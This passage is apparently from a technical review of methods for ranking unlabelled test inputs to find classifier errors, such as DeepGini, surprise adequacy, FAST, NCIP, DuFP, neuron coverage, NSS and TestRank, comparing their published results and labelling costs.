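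Some published values are above this maximum, which can happen only when many inputs have tied scores. Ties are likely for the KL score, because all 50 runs agree on most easy images, and for top probability, because computers round values very near 1 to exactly 1. These two scores may therefore owe part of their lead to ties among easy images rather than to a better ordering of the difficult ones.

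Adding adversarial images raised the correlation for top probability to between 0.64 and 0.78. Ma and colleagues suggest that the artificial noise in these images makes the networks less confident. But four of the five attacks also doubled the test set by adding images that the network got wrong, which brought the error rate to about one half and the maximum possible correlation to 0.71. Much of the increase would have occurred even if the scores had become no better at ranking images.

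### The scores as baselines in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use these scores mainly as baselines for new methods, including methods for other kinds of data. *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* uses entropy, DeepGini and margin as baselines for networks that process graphs, and *RiskBlend* (2026) uses DeepGini for classifiers of tabular data.

Li and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison, running all four scores on clean, corrupted and adversarial versions of four image and two text datasets. In each of the 18 settings, the APFD of the best and worst scores differed by at most 0.014. DeepGini and top probability were always within 0.001 of each other. Entropy came first on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST but last on all three versions of ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes. The ImageNet-100 result fits entropy's sensitivity to small probabilities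 spread over many classes.

Li and colleagues were surprised that several recent methods had no consistent advantage over these simple scores, despite needing more information and computing time. But their own new method, which uses the training data, beat DeepGini in all 18 settings.

Liu and colleagues found equally small differences over whole orderings. On every network, the four scores' results differed by at most 0.007 as a share of the area under the ideal curve. The differences were larger for the first 500 inputs alone, as these five of their 14 combinations show.

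| Dataset and network | Classes | Gini | Entropy | Margin | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, transformer | 2 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.541 | 0.530 | 0.541 | 0.545 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 100 | 0.793 | 0.774 | 0.735 | 0.801 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-152 | 200 | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.905 | 0.901 |
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet-201 | 200 | 0.896 | 0.903 | 0.820 | 0.883 |

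The four scores tie exactly on IMDB, a two-class collection of film reviews, as expected from their formulas. With 100 or 200 classes they differ by up to 0.083, but none is consistently best. Margin is the best of the four on one TinyImageNet network and the worst on the other. Across all 14 combinations, top probability beat the Gini score in six, lost in five and tied in three. Top probability should do better on a perfectly calibrated network, so this near-even split suggests that calibration errors matter about as much as the choice of formula. A tester loses little by starting with top probability, which is the easiest score to explain.

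Monte Carlo dropout did much worse in the same experiments. It scored below DeepGini over the whole ordering in 13 of the 14 combinations, and below random order in three (a ResNet and a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, and another ResNet on TinyImageNet). Networks of these types usually train without dropout, so switching off neurons at test time may damage them. Ma and colleagues warn that too high a dropout rate degrades a network, and their own dropout scores were much closer to those of top probability.

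Dropout's extra runs also take time. On the smallest MNIST network, Liu and colleagues measured 6.4 seconds for dropout and 5.5 seconds for the single-run scores. On the TinyImageNet ResNet, dropout took 749 seconds and the single-run scores took 19, a ratio of about 39. Twelve minutes of computing still costs little compared with a radiologist's time, so dropout would be worth running if it found more errors, but in these comparisons it usually found fewer.

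## What if the network is confident and wrong?

Ranking by uncertainty fails in two ways. The network is uncertain about some inputs that it gets right, and labeling these uses up the tester's budget without exposing an error. It also gets some inputs wrong with high confidence, and the ranking puts these so late that a tester with a small budget never labels them.

Networks make both confident errors and uncertain correct predictions on ordinary test data. In a robustness study that Hu and colleagues released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, one CIFAR-10 network misclassified 1,256 of its 10,000 test images. The 1,000 images with the highest Gini scores included about 540 of these errors. A tester who labelled only those 1,000 images would have found that the network got about 460 of them right, and would have missed about 716 errors among the rest. Labelling more images in order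 of score would soon reach some of the missed errors, but the most confident ones are near the end of the ranking.

### Planting difficult images in the pool

Hu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to generate many such inputs and find out how much damage they can do. The algorithm starts from a test image and makes 200 altered copies by changing the contrast or brightness or by adding blur or noise. It keeps the copy closest to the goal, mixes pixels from other promising copies, and alters the results again, for up to 200 rounds. They limited how far any pixel could change to try to keep the images recognisable, but the limit was ten times looser for MNIST than for the other datasets.

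For CIFAR-10, an uncertain but correct image had to stay correctly classified, with a top probability of at most 0.5 and a gap of at most 0.01 between the two leading classes. A confident error needed a probability for a wrong class above 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.5 on CIFAR-100. If no copy meets the conditions after 200 rounds, the published algorithm returns one anyway, so some planted images may be less extreme than intended.

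The study covered eight selection methods and random choice on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of traffic signs, with two networks per dataset. The labelling budget was 10% of the test set, and the researchers planted that many images. The table shows test relative coverage averaged over the ten networks. It omits two methods, MCP and TestRank, because the 2023 paper gives conflicting scores for them on the original pools.

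| Method | Original pool | With uncertain but correct images | With confident errors | Share of planted confident errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 9% |
| Top probability | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0% |
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 1% |
| ATS (varied output patterns) | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 1% |
| PRIMA (altered inputs and networks) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 7% |
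| Distance-based surprise adequacy | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 9% |

When the pool included uncertain but correctly classified images, the score for selection by top probability fell by 86.85%, to below that of random selection. The test was designed to be close to a worst case. On CIFAR-10, the planted images could fill the budget of 1,000, and their leading classes were almost tied, so any uncertainty measure would rank them first. An ordinary pool is unlikely to contain so many such images, and with half as many, roughly half the budget would remain for other inputs.

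More worryingly, DeepGini and top probability found practically none of the planted confident errors on any of the ten networks. Random choice found about 9% of them because it picked about 1,000 of the 11,000 images to label.

The overall scores partly obscure this failure. If a network already makes more errors than the budget can cover, extra errors that nobody labels don't change test relative coverage. On one CIFAR-100 network, DeepGini scored 0.79 before and after Hu and colleagues planted 1,000 confident errors, although it found none of them. On an MNIST network with only 113 original errors, the same change to the pool cut DeepGini's score from 0.95 to 0.11.

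### Distance from the training data

A network can be confident about an input that is unlike anything in its training data. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) proposes measuring that difference directly. The method runs an input through the network, records the neurons' outputs as a list of numbers called the activation trace, and compares it with the traces of training inputs that the network assigns to the same class.

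The likelihood-based score centres a smooth bump on each training trace and adds up the bumps' heights at the new input's position. The total estimates how dense the training examples are there. The score is the negative logarithm of that total, so it is high where training examples are rare.

Their distance-based score divides one distance by another:

$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to } x_a}{\text{distance from } x_a \text{ to } x_b}$$

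Here $x_a$ is the training input nearest to $x$ with the same predicted class, and $x_b$ is the training input nearest to $x_a$ that the network assigns to any other class. The denominator measures how far apart the classes are in that region.

Suppose a network classifies three handwritten digits as "4", each with probability 0.99, and gives the remaining 0.01 to "9". The first is an ordinary 4. The second is a 9 with an ornate tail that no training image has. The third is a 9 whose loop is open at the top, so it looks much like a 4.

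| Digit | Gini score | Distance to nearest training "4" | Distance from there to another class | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 4 | 0.02 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 9 with an ornate tail | 0.02 | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 9 with an open loop | 0.02 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |

The Gini score doesn't distinguish the three images. Ranking them by distance moves the ornate 9 to the front but puts the open-looped 9 behind the ordinary 4. The network's internal activity for the open-looped 9 is almost the same as for a typical 4, so no distance computed from that activity will expose the error.

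Unusual inputs are not always errors either. In the earlier hospital example, if the new scanner's images have activation traces unlike those of the training scans, ranking by distance would move the whole batch toward the front, including the 60% that the network classified correctly. Labeling them first would still be a good use of labels, since the network made far fewer errors on the old scanner's images.

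Kim and colleagues found that accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fell as they included more surprising test images. They also trained simple detectors to separate adversarial images from originals using the distance-based score. They measured each detector by the chance that it rated a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random original, so guessing gives 50%. With every neuron included, the detectors scored 97% to 99% on MNIST and 72% to 93% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, but the choice of neurons mattered. With the likelihood-based score from the MNIST network's last hidden layer, the result for one attack was only 38%, because many of the altered images, like the open-looped 9, were less surprising than the originals.

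On ordinary data, sorting tests by distance-based surprise adequacy works roughly as well as sorting them by uncertainty. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the distance-based score beat DeepGini over the whole ordering in six of 14 combinations of network and dataset, while the likelihood-based score lost in all 14.

Something seems to have gone wrong in Hu and colleagues' experiment with planted confident errors, which appears to refute distance-based selection. On one CIFAR-100 network, the distance-based score selected about 740 errors with 1,000 labels before the planting and only about 340 afterwards. The score of an original image depends only on that image and the training data. The planted errors took about 100 places in the selection, so they could have displaced at most 100 original errors, and because each would have replaced one error with another, the total should not have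 fallen. Hu and colleagues suggest that the planted images changed the distances between test and training data, but that can't explain a change for the original images. A coding mistake or an undescribed change in the set-up seems more likely, and the experiment needs repeating before anyone counts it against distance methods.

### Neighbours with labels

A selection method can also compare the network's prediction with the labels of similar training examples. If the network predicts "4" with high confidence, but seven of the ten training images nearest to the input in the network's internal features are labelled "9", there is reason to doubt the prediction.

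In *Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced DATIS, a method that first calculates an uncertainty score from the distances between a test input and its nearest training examples. It then compares the selected inputs with one another and drops those that probably expose the same fault. DATIS beat 15 other methods on eight combinations of data and network, with several kinds of test input.

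The advantage was smaller in a later comparison by a different team. Li and colleagues, whose 2026 paper also tested FAST and surprise adequacy, ran DATIS's ranking step alone because the full method doesn't order the whole pool. That step had a higher APFD than DeepGini in only four of 18 settings. Its APFD of 0.957 on DBPedia, a collection of 70,000 test texts in 14 classes, was the best of any method, compared with 0.907 for DeepGini. On the original SVHN images, it scored 0.818 and DeepGini scored 0.887. These scores cover all errors, so they don't show whether DATIS finds more of the confident ones.

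The open-looped 9 would probably defeat DATIS as well, because its nearest training examples are real 4s with correct labels.

### Removing features that add false confidence

In *FAST*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of false confidence inside the network. They measured how much each feature in a late layer contributed to confident predictions. On a Fashion-MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 network, the features that contributed least to confident correct predictions could still contribute a good deal to confident errors. FAST switches those features off before it computes an uncertainty score.

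FAST prepares once for each class by collecting training images of the class that the network classified correctly with a probability above 0.9. It then sets one feature at a time to zero and records the drop in the average probability for the class as that feature's contribution. If the average for "4" is 0.97 and falls to 0.60 without one feature and to 0.96 without another, their contributions are 0.37 and 0.01. FAST marks a fixed share of the features for removal, choosing those with the smallest contributions.

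To rank a test input, FAST runs the network normally to get the predicted class. It then sets the features marked for that class to zero, runs the remaining layers again, and calculates the Gini score from the new probabilities. If a 9 was misread as "4" with probability 0.99 largely because of a removed feature, its probability for "4" falls and it moves up the ordering. A confident error that depends on the same features as a real 4 stays where it was.

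Chen and colleagues tested eight networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On the original images, FAST had an average APFD of 0.854, compared with 0.830 for DeepGini. On images altered by noise, blur and similar corruptions, the averages were 0.736 and 0.712. FAST beat DeepGini on every network in both conditions. At small budgets, its test relative coverage was 9.5% to 17.6% higher than that of the uncertainty scores, depending on the dataset. These gains are averages over all errors, although a comparison of confident errors with confident correct predictions motivated the method.

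FAST did much worse in the 2026 comparison. It scored below DeepGini on all six unaltered test sets and above it in only four of the 12 corrupted and adversarial settings. On ImageNet-100 it trailed by at least six points on APFD's 100-point scale in all three conditions. Jialuo Chen, lead author on the *FAST* paper, also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation. The two papers used different networks, and FAST's results depend on the chosen layer and the share of features removed. A tester would have to check these settings on labelled data before relying on the method.

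### Instability across training checkpoints

Developers often save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training. Earlier checkpoints may have given very different answers for an input on which the final network is confident. Liu and colleagues' 2026 method, NCIP, uses this instability as a warning sign.

The "NC" stands for neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training, when a classifier makes almost no errors on its training data but its training loss is still falling. The features of all training inputs in a class move towards their average. The class averages spread out until every pair is separated by the same angle, which is 120 degrees for three classes. The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average, and the network in effect assigns an input to the class with the nearest average.

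To choose checkpoints, NCIP calculates the cosine of the angle between every pair of class weight vectors in each checkpoint, then takes the standard deviation of these cosines. A small standard deviation means the classes are evenly spread. NCIP starts with the final checkpoint and repeatedly adds the one whose value differs most from those already chosen, until it has 30. It chooses from the last 90% of the checkpoints, so the set includes networks with different degrees of collapse, not only the most collapsed ones.

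It then measures how far each checkpoint's probabilities are from the final ones:

$$d_m(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\left|p_i^{\text{final}} - p_i^{(m)}\right|$$

Here $p_i^{(m)}$ is the probability of class $i$ at checkpoint $m$. The instability score is the average of $d_m(x)$ over the chosen checkpoints, including the final one. Suppose the final checkpoint of a two-class network gives "4" a probability of 0.99, and three earlier checkpoints gave it 0.98, 0.55 and 0.30. The differences are 0.01, 0.44 and 0.69, plus zero for the final checkpoint, so the score is 0.285. An input that received 0.99 at every checkpoint scores zero.

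The final ranking rescales this instability and the margin score to a common spread, then adds them. A confident error has a low margin score, so it ranks high only if its instability is large enough to compensate. An error that the network has made confidently since early in training scores low on both.

NCIP beat DeepGini in 13 of the 14 combinations over the whole ordering, and in 13 over the first 500 inputs. At 500 inputs, the average share of the area under the ideal curve was 0.65 for DeepGini and 0.70 for NCIP. The largest gain, from 0.496 to 0.704, was on a network that classifies film reviews. When the test sets included adversarial images, NCIP was clearly better over the whole ordering but not over the first 500 inputs (0.962 against 0.964).

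Choosing checkpoints carefully seems to matter more than instability alone. Over whole orderings, instability without that choice averaged 0.885, barely above DeepGini's 0.883. Choosing checkpoints by their angles raised the average to 0.903, though more than half of that increase came from a single film-review network. Adding the margin raised it to 0.909. These averages combine confident and uncertain errors, so the gain could come largely from ordering already uncertain inputs better.

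### Combining ambiguity with atypicality

DuFP, the 2026 method from Li and colleagues, combines two measures of where an input lies among the training examples. Ambiguity measures whether another class fits the input nearly as well as the predicted class, and atypicality measures whether the input is far from the predicted class's training examples.

To answer both, DuFP takes the features from the network's second-to-last layer and finds the distance $r_c$ from the input to a fairly near training example of each class $c$. It doesn't use the very nearest one but the $k$-th nearest, with $k$ in proportion to the size of the class. A short distance means that training examples of that class are dense around the input. If the classes are equally large and there are $d$ features, the two scores reduce to

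$$\text{ambiguity} = \left(\frac{r_{\text{predicted}}}{r_{\text{rival}}}\right)^d, \qquad \text{atypicality} \propto \left(r_{\text{predicted}}\right)^d$$

where the rival is the best-fitting class other than the predicted one. Suppose one input is 0.4 from the predicted class and 0.5 from its rival, while another is 0.8 and 1.0 away. Their ambiguity is the same because both ratios are 0.8, but the second input is farther from all known examples, so it gets a higher atypicality score.

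DuFP takes the logarithms of both scores, rescales them from 0 to 1 over the pool, and normally gives ambiguity a weight of 0.8 and atypicality 0.2. For ImageNet-100, the researchers cut atypicality's weight to 0.01 because each class had few training examples relative to the number of features. Across their datasets, combining the scores usually worked better than using either alone, with ambiguity contributing more.

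Li and colleagues illustrate the combination with artificial data in which two classes form interlocking crescents. Ambiguity gave high scores to errors between the crescents but low scores to many errors outside both. Atypicality did the reverse, so the combined score covered both regions. The ornate 9 would therefore move up DuFP's ordering, but the open-looped 9 would not, because it is close to the 4s and far from the 9s.

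Compared with 22 other methods, DuFP had the best APFD in 14 of 18 settings and the second-best in the remaining four. On unaltered test sets, its APFD was 0.005 to 0.049 higher than DeepGini's. The gains were much larger on some pools in which half the images were adversarial.

| Pool with adversarial images | DeepGini | DuFP |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.516 | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.496 | 0.556 |
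| SVHN | 0.503 | 0.658 |

DeepGini did about as well as random order on these pools, so the errors must have been, on the whole, about as confident as the correct predictions. That makes these results the best available evidence that distance helps with confident errors when they occur in realistic numbers. The evidence is still indirect, because Li and colleagues did not score confident errors separately, and attacked images may differ from the confident errors that occur in use. A ranking by neuron coverage also beat DuFP on the SVHN pool, with a score of 0.694.

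### What the remedies require

All five methods need more than the output probabilities, and four of them need the training data. Li and colleagues timed four of the five on the same computer, where DeepGini took less than a tenth of a second once it had the probabilities.

| Method | What the tester needs | CIFAR-10 | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based surprise adequacy | Training inputs, internal activity | 17 min 39 s | over 10 h |
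| DATIS, ranking step | Labelled training data, internal features | 15 s | 24 min 51 s |
| FAST | Labelled training data, ability to switch off features | 7 s | 1 h 32 min |
| DuFP | Labelled training data, internal features | 11 s | 19 min 5 s |

DBPedia takes longer mainly because it has 560,000 training texts. A tester can also reuse much of the preparation for FAST and DuFP when ranking another pool with the same network.

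NCIP needs no training data, but it does need saved checkpoints from training. On Liu and colleagues' largest ResNet, choosing the checkpoints took 148 seconds and ranking the pool took another 374, compared with 19 seconds for the single-run scores. Liu and colleagues intend NCIP for teams that develop or maintain their own networks.

A hospital that bought its network may have neither the training data nor the checkpoints. It can still use part of its labelling budget on a random sample of the scans that the network classifies with high confidence. If 2% of those predictions are wrong, labelling 100 of them would reveal two errors on average. This is a slow way to find errors, but it also lets the hospital estimate how common they are.

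## Does looking at neurons, altered copies of the network or a second model help?

Surprise adequacy compares a network's internal activity on an input with its activity on the training data. Neuron coverage, an older method, uses this activity to measure how much of the network a set of tests has exercised. The idea comes from code coverage in ordinary software, where programmers try to write tests that run every line because tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never run.

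### Counting active neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the basic measure. A neuron counts as covered if its output is above a threshold $t$ for at least one input $x$ in the test set $T$. If the network's neurons form the set $N$, then

$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Suppose a layer has four neurons whose outputs ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data, and the threshold is 0.5.

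| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Input A covers neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 50%. Adding B changes nothing, because B activates the same two neurons. Adding C covers neuron 2 and raises coverage to 75%.

*DeepGauge* (2018) introduced a finer measure, k-multisection coverage. It divides each neuron's range on the training data into $k$ equal sections and measures the share of these sections that the tests reach. With $k = 4$, the toy layer has 16 sections. Input A reaches one section per neuron, or 25%. A and B together reach five sections (31%), while A and C reach eight (50%). Other measures in *DeepGauge* count outputs beyond the training range, because defects may also lie in such corner cases.

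To select tests by coverage, a tester usually picks whichever input adds the most coverage to those already chosen, and repeating this takes a long time on a large pool. In *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2024), selection by k-multisection coverage generally took several hours with each neuron's range divided into 1,000 sections.

### Why coverage misses errors

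A tester who selects inputs by basic coverage can soon run out of uncovered neurons. LeNet-1, a small network that recognizes digits, has 3,350 neurons. If each chosen input activated half of the neurons still uncovered, 12 inputs would cover practically all of them. The remaining inputs would then add nothing, so the tester would have no reason to prefer one to another.

The k-multisection measure takes longer to reach 100%, but it can't rank individual inputs. Feng and colleagues point out that almost every input, taken alone, gets the same score, because it reaches one section of each neuron's range. In the toy layer, A, B and C all score 25%.

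The analogy with code coverage is also weak. An unexecuted line may contain a bug that only running it can reveal, but a network can make both correct and incorrect predictions with the same active neurons. Covering a neuron therefore gives little evidence of whether it behaves correctly.

Several experiments support this objection. In *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, Huang, Bu and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that test sets with higher coverage don't have a higher share of mispredictions. The studies are by Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) and Yan and colleagues (2020). Li, Li and colleagues cite the two 2020 studies in *TestRank* (2021) for the stronger claim that the correlation can be negative. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*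 (2022) also reports that many coverage measures respond poorly to how varied a test set is and how well it detects defects.

In Huang and colleagues' own results from 2024, selecting inputs by coverage worked about as well as choosing them at random. They selected 5% of the pool for each of eight combinations of network and dataset. On average, the network mispredicted 25.3% of the inputs chosen by basic coverage, 26.7% of those chosen by k-multisection coverage and 25.3% of those chosen at random. K-multisection coverage found about twice as many mispredicted inputs as random choice on one MNIST network (42.2% against 21.3%) but only about half as many on one CIFAR-10 network (16.4% against 30.9%), and a tester can't know in advance which result to expect.

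High coverage shows that tests exercise features the network learned in training, but *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that the tests may share the training data's biases. A better formula might not solve this problem. For example, if a hospital's network learned only from scans of adults, a test set of adult scans could cover every neuron and still reveal nothing about the network's errors on children's scans.

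### Can a better coverage measure help?

Defenders of coverage reply that the early measures were too crude. In *NPC* (2022), Xie and colleagues argue that a coarse measure misses parts of a network's decision logic, while a very fine one needs a huge number of inputs. They propose neuron path coverage, which finds the paths through the layers that matter most for a decision and measures how many of these paths the tests exercise.

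*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) criticizes the older measures for treating neurons separately and reducing continuous outputs to "covered" or "not covered". In the toy layer, after A and C, an input D with outputs 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1 adds nothing to either measure, because each neuron has already produced an output in the same section. Yet D activates neurons 1 and 2 together, which neither A nor C did. The paper proposes a measure based on the distribution of a whole layer's outputs, including how densely they cluster.

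Such measures may better describe how varied a test set is, but an unusual pattern of activity isn't necessarily an error. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, an average of 26.2% of the inputs selected by neuron path coverage were mispredicted, less than one percentage point above random choice. Coverage did order the adversarial SVHN pool described in the previous section better than DuFP. It may also be useful for judging a whole test set or guiding fuzzers such as DeepHunter, but there is little reason to use it to choose inputs when the labelling budget is small.

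### How strongly do neurons react?

NSS, the method that Huang and colleagues introduced, also uses internal activity, but it measures how much that activity changes when the input changes slightly. It makes one altered copy $x'$ of each input $x$ by shifting, rotating, scaling, shearing or blurring the image, or by changing its contrast or brightness. The score adds up the changes in the outputs of a set $S$ of sensitive neurons:

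$$\text{NSS}(x) = \sum_{i \in S} |N_i(x) - N_i(x')|$$

Here $N_i(x)$ is the output of neuron $i$. In one of the paper's examples, an alteration changes three neurons' outputs for one input from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, so the score is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. For another input, the three outputs don't change and the score is zero, so the tester labels the first input earlier.

To find the sensitive neurons, NSS alters a random 10% of the pool and keeps the 10% of neurons whose outputs change most in total. Huang and colleagues normally take these neurons from the last layer that extracts features. On MNIST with LeNet-1, this shortcut reduced the running time from 383 seconds to 42.

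The table shows the share of mispredictions among the selected inputs when the budget is 5% of the pool. The right-hand column averages this share over all eight combinations of network and dataset.

| Method | MNIST, LeNet-1 | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| NSS | 81.8% | 74.2% |
| PRIMA | 64.7% | 55.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 62.0% | 58.7% |
| DeepGini | 61.8% | 56.2% |
| Top probability | 60.5% | 60.2% |
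| ATS | 58.7% | 53.5% |
| Likelihood-based surprise adequacy | 43.6% | 40.2% |
| k-multisection coverage | 42.2% | 26.7% |
| Basic coverage | 22.6% | 25.3% |
| Distance-based surprise adequacy | 22.2% | 28.3% |
| Random choice | 21.3% | 25.3% |
| Neuron path coverage | 20.2% | 26.2% |

NSS was the best method in seven of the eight combinations. It uses no labels to choose tests, so its budget doesn't leave any out. On LeNet-5 with SVHN, PRIMA did better, scoring 60.1% to NSS's 52.7%. On the other SVHN network, NSS scored lower than top probability at larger budgets, with 43.3% against 52.1% when the budget was 20% of the pool.

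The set-up probably favours NSS. Huang and colleagues built the pool by altering every test image with one of the same seven operations that NSS uses for scoring. They also used under-trained networks so there would be enough errors to find. LeNet-1 classified only 89.5% of the original MNIST images correctly, which is poor for that dataset. A comparison on unaltered images and fully trained networks would be more convincing.

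Some of the baseline scores also look odd. Top probability beat DeepGini by 15 points on one Fashion-MNIST network, although the two scores gave almost identical orderings in the 2026 comparison of ambiguity and atypicality. Distance-based surprise adequacy was barely better than random choice here but was competitive with DeepGini in the experiments on training checkpoints. Different pools may explain part of this, but the baseline code is worth checking before relying on the size of NSS's lead.

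Huang and colleagues describe an experiment with single alterations differently in the two versions of their paper, which makes it hard to interpret. Both versions report the same scores for one CIFAR-10 network, from 44.8% with rotation to 81.4% with blur. The 2023 version presents them as results on seven pools, each made with one kind of alteration, while the 2024 version presents them as the effect of changing the alteration that NSS uses for scoring. If the 2023 description is right, the 81.4% is less impressive than it looks, because random choice scored 66.3% on the blurred pool.

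Huang and colleagues argue that NSS can find confident errors because internal neurons may react strongly even when the final probabilities look certain, but they did not score confident errors separately. Another of their experiments suggests that altering the input may matter as much as having access to internal neurons. When they calculated the score from the network's final layer instead, it still beat DeepGini in seven of eight combinations at a 20% budget. A hospital that can see only its network's outputs could therefore try altering each scan slightly and checking how much the output changes.

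### Altering the network as well

PRIMA extends this idea by altering both the input and the network. It is based on mutation testing in ordinary software, where programmers deliberately change a program and check whether their tests detect the change. *GraphPrior* (2023) describes PRIMA as combining mutation analysis with learning to rank, which means training a model to put likely errors first.

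Suppose a network predicts "4" for two images, and a tester makes 100 slightly altered copies of the network. Sixty copies predict a different digit for the first image, but only three do for the second. The first prediction is more likely to be wrong, especially if small changes to the image also change the prediction. PRIMA records how each input's prediction changes when the network or the input is altered, and its ranking model learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each kind of change.

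These extra runs helped little in Huang and colleagues' comparison. PRIMA used 100 altered networks but averaged 55.6% at the 5% budget, slightly below DeepGini and 4.6 points below top probability. In the earlier experiment with planted confident errors, PRIMA found slightly fewer of those errors than random choice.

Huang and colleagues report the number of altered networks but not the number of labels used to train PRIMA's ranking model. Their 5% budget covers only the inputs selected from the pool, so any training labels were extra. PRIMA usually did worse than top probability even without counting those labels, and counting them could only make PRIMA look worse.

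### Learning from known errors

TestRank (Li et al., 2021) trains a second model to predict which inputs the first one will misclassify. It builds on the observation that if a network has misclassified several labelled images, it may also misclassify unlabelled images that resemble them. This could help find errors far from the boundary between two classes, where the network is usually confident.

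TestRank first trains a separate image network, without labels, to turn similar images into similar lists of numbers. It then builds a graph that connects each image to its 100 nearest neighbours, with stronger connections to closer ones. To save time, it leaves out connections between two unlabelled images.

Some images in the graph have labels, so the tester knows whether the network under test classified them correctly. A graph neural network, which combines information from connected images, learns to predict these right-or-wrong results. TestRank then feeds the graph network's output and the raw output scores of the network under test into another small network, which estimates the chance that each unlabelled image is mispredicted.

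TestRank could even catch the open-looped 9 from the previous section, if the separate image network places it near other open-looped 9s that the original network is known to have misread. Without labelled errors nearby, TestRank would have little evidence that the original network misreads this 9.

The separate image network seems important. When the researchers used features from the network under test instead, the score fell on all six networks they checked, by an average of 9.3 points. The paper reports an average fall of 6.23 points, apparently because it divides the total by nine networks instead of six.

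Li and colleagues tested TestRank on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL10 (a smaller collection of object photographs), using three networks for each dataset. They averaged test relative coverage over budgets up to the number of mispredictions in the pool. TestRank beat DeepGini on all nine networks, by 2.6 to 20.1 percentage points.

TestRank's average lead over DeepGini was larger when the network's training sample had too many images from some classes and too few from others. On the six networks with these skewed samples, TestRank averaged 85.8% and DeepGini 71.8%, compared with 73.9% and 66.9% on the three networks with ordinary random samples. Skewed training data can produce many errors in the same underrepresented classes, which makes neighbouring errors a better guide. With neighbour information alone, TestRank beat DeepGini on only three networks, all trained on skewed samples.

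### What do TestRank's labels cost?

TestRank used 8,000 labelled images for CIFAR-10, 10,000 for SVHN and 1,500 for STL10 before it selected any tests. Each set was about a fifth of the images available for testing. Li and colleagues did not count these labels toward the budget, and DeepGini and the other baselines did not use them.

TestRank's need for 8,000 labelled images makes a large difference to a team that starts without labels. Suppose the team can label 9,000 images for the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training data, which mispredicts about 30% of the pool. At DeepGini's average rate of 67%, the team would find about 6,000 mispredictions, or somewhat fewer because the rate falls as the budget grows. With TestRank, the team would first label 8,000 random images and find about 2,400 mispredictions. Even if the network mispredicted all 1,000 remaining selections, the total would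 be only 3,400.

The comparison is fairer for a team that already has thousands of labelled results from earlier tests. Li and colleagues have this situation in mind, where TestRank can use the old labels without extra labelling work. But the old labels may be less useful if the data have changed since, and another method might also learn from them. Giving every method the same labelled set would show how much TestRank's graph adds.

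### Combining several scores

A meta-model is a simpler kind of second model. It takes several scores for the same input and learns from labelled examples how to combine them into one estimated chance of error. With an uncertainty score $u(x)$ and a distance score $d(x)$, for example, it could use

$$\hat r(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bu(x) + cd(x))}}$$

Training chooses the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ so that known errors tend to get high values. Suppose they are −3, 4 and 2, and the scores are the Gini score and distance-based surprise adequacy. For the three digits in the previous section, which all had a Gini score of 0.02, the estimated chance of error would be about 15% for the ornate 9 and 6% for both the ordinary 4 and the open-looped 9. The distance score helps the meta-model pick out the ornate 9, but neither score separates the open-looped 9 from the ordinary 4.

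The inputs to a meta-model can therefore matter more than its formula. Combining only entropy, margin, the Gini score and top probability gives it four versions of nearly the same information. *Prioritizing Test Inputs for DNNs Using Training Dynamics* introduces TDPR, which uses a learned ranker to combine features of how the network's behaviour on an input changed during training. TDPR beat seven other methods in experiments on eight combinations of data and network. However, its ranker also has to learn from examples with known outcomes, and a fair comparison should count any labels collected for that purpose.

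A meta-model with three parameters needs far fewer labels than a graph network, but it still needs enough errors to learn from. If a network mispredicts 2% of its inputs, a random sample of 500 contains only about ten errors. A hospital could find errors faster by labeling more of the scans with uncertain predictions, but the meta-model would then learn very little about scans with confident predictions.

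## How can selection avoid finding the same fault again and again?

Most of the methods described so far score each input independently of the others. Suppose a dirty scanner leaves the same smudge on 200 scans, and the smudge makes the network uncertain. All 200 scans get high uncertainty scores, so a tester who can label 100 scans may use every label on the same fault. To avoid this, a method has to compare the candidates with one another and select ones that differ.

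### Spreading tests out

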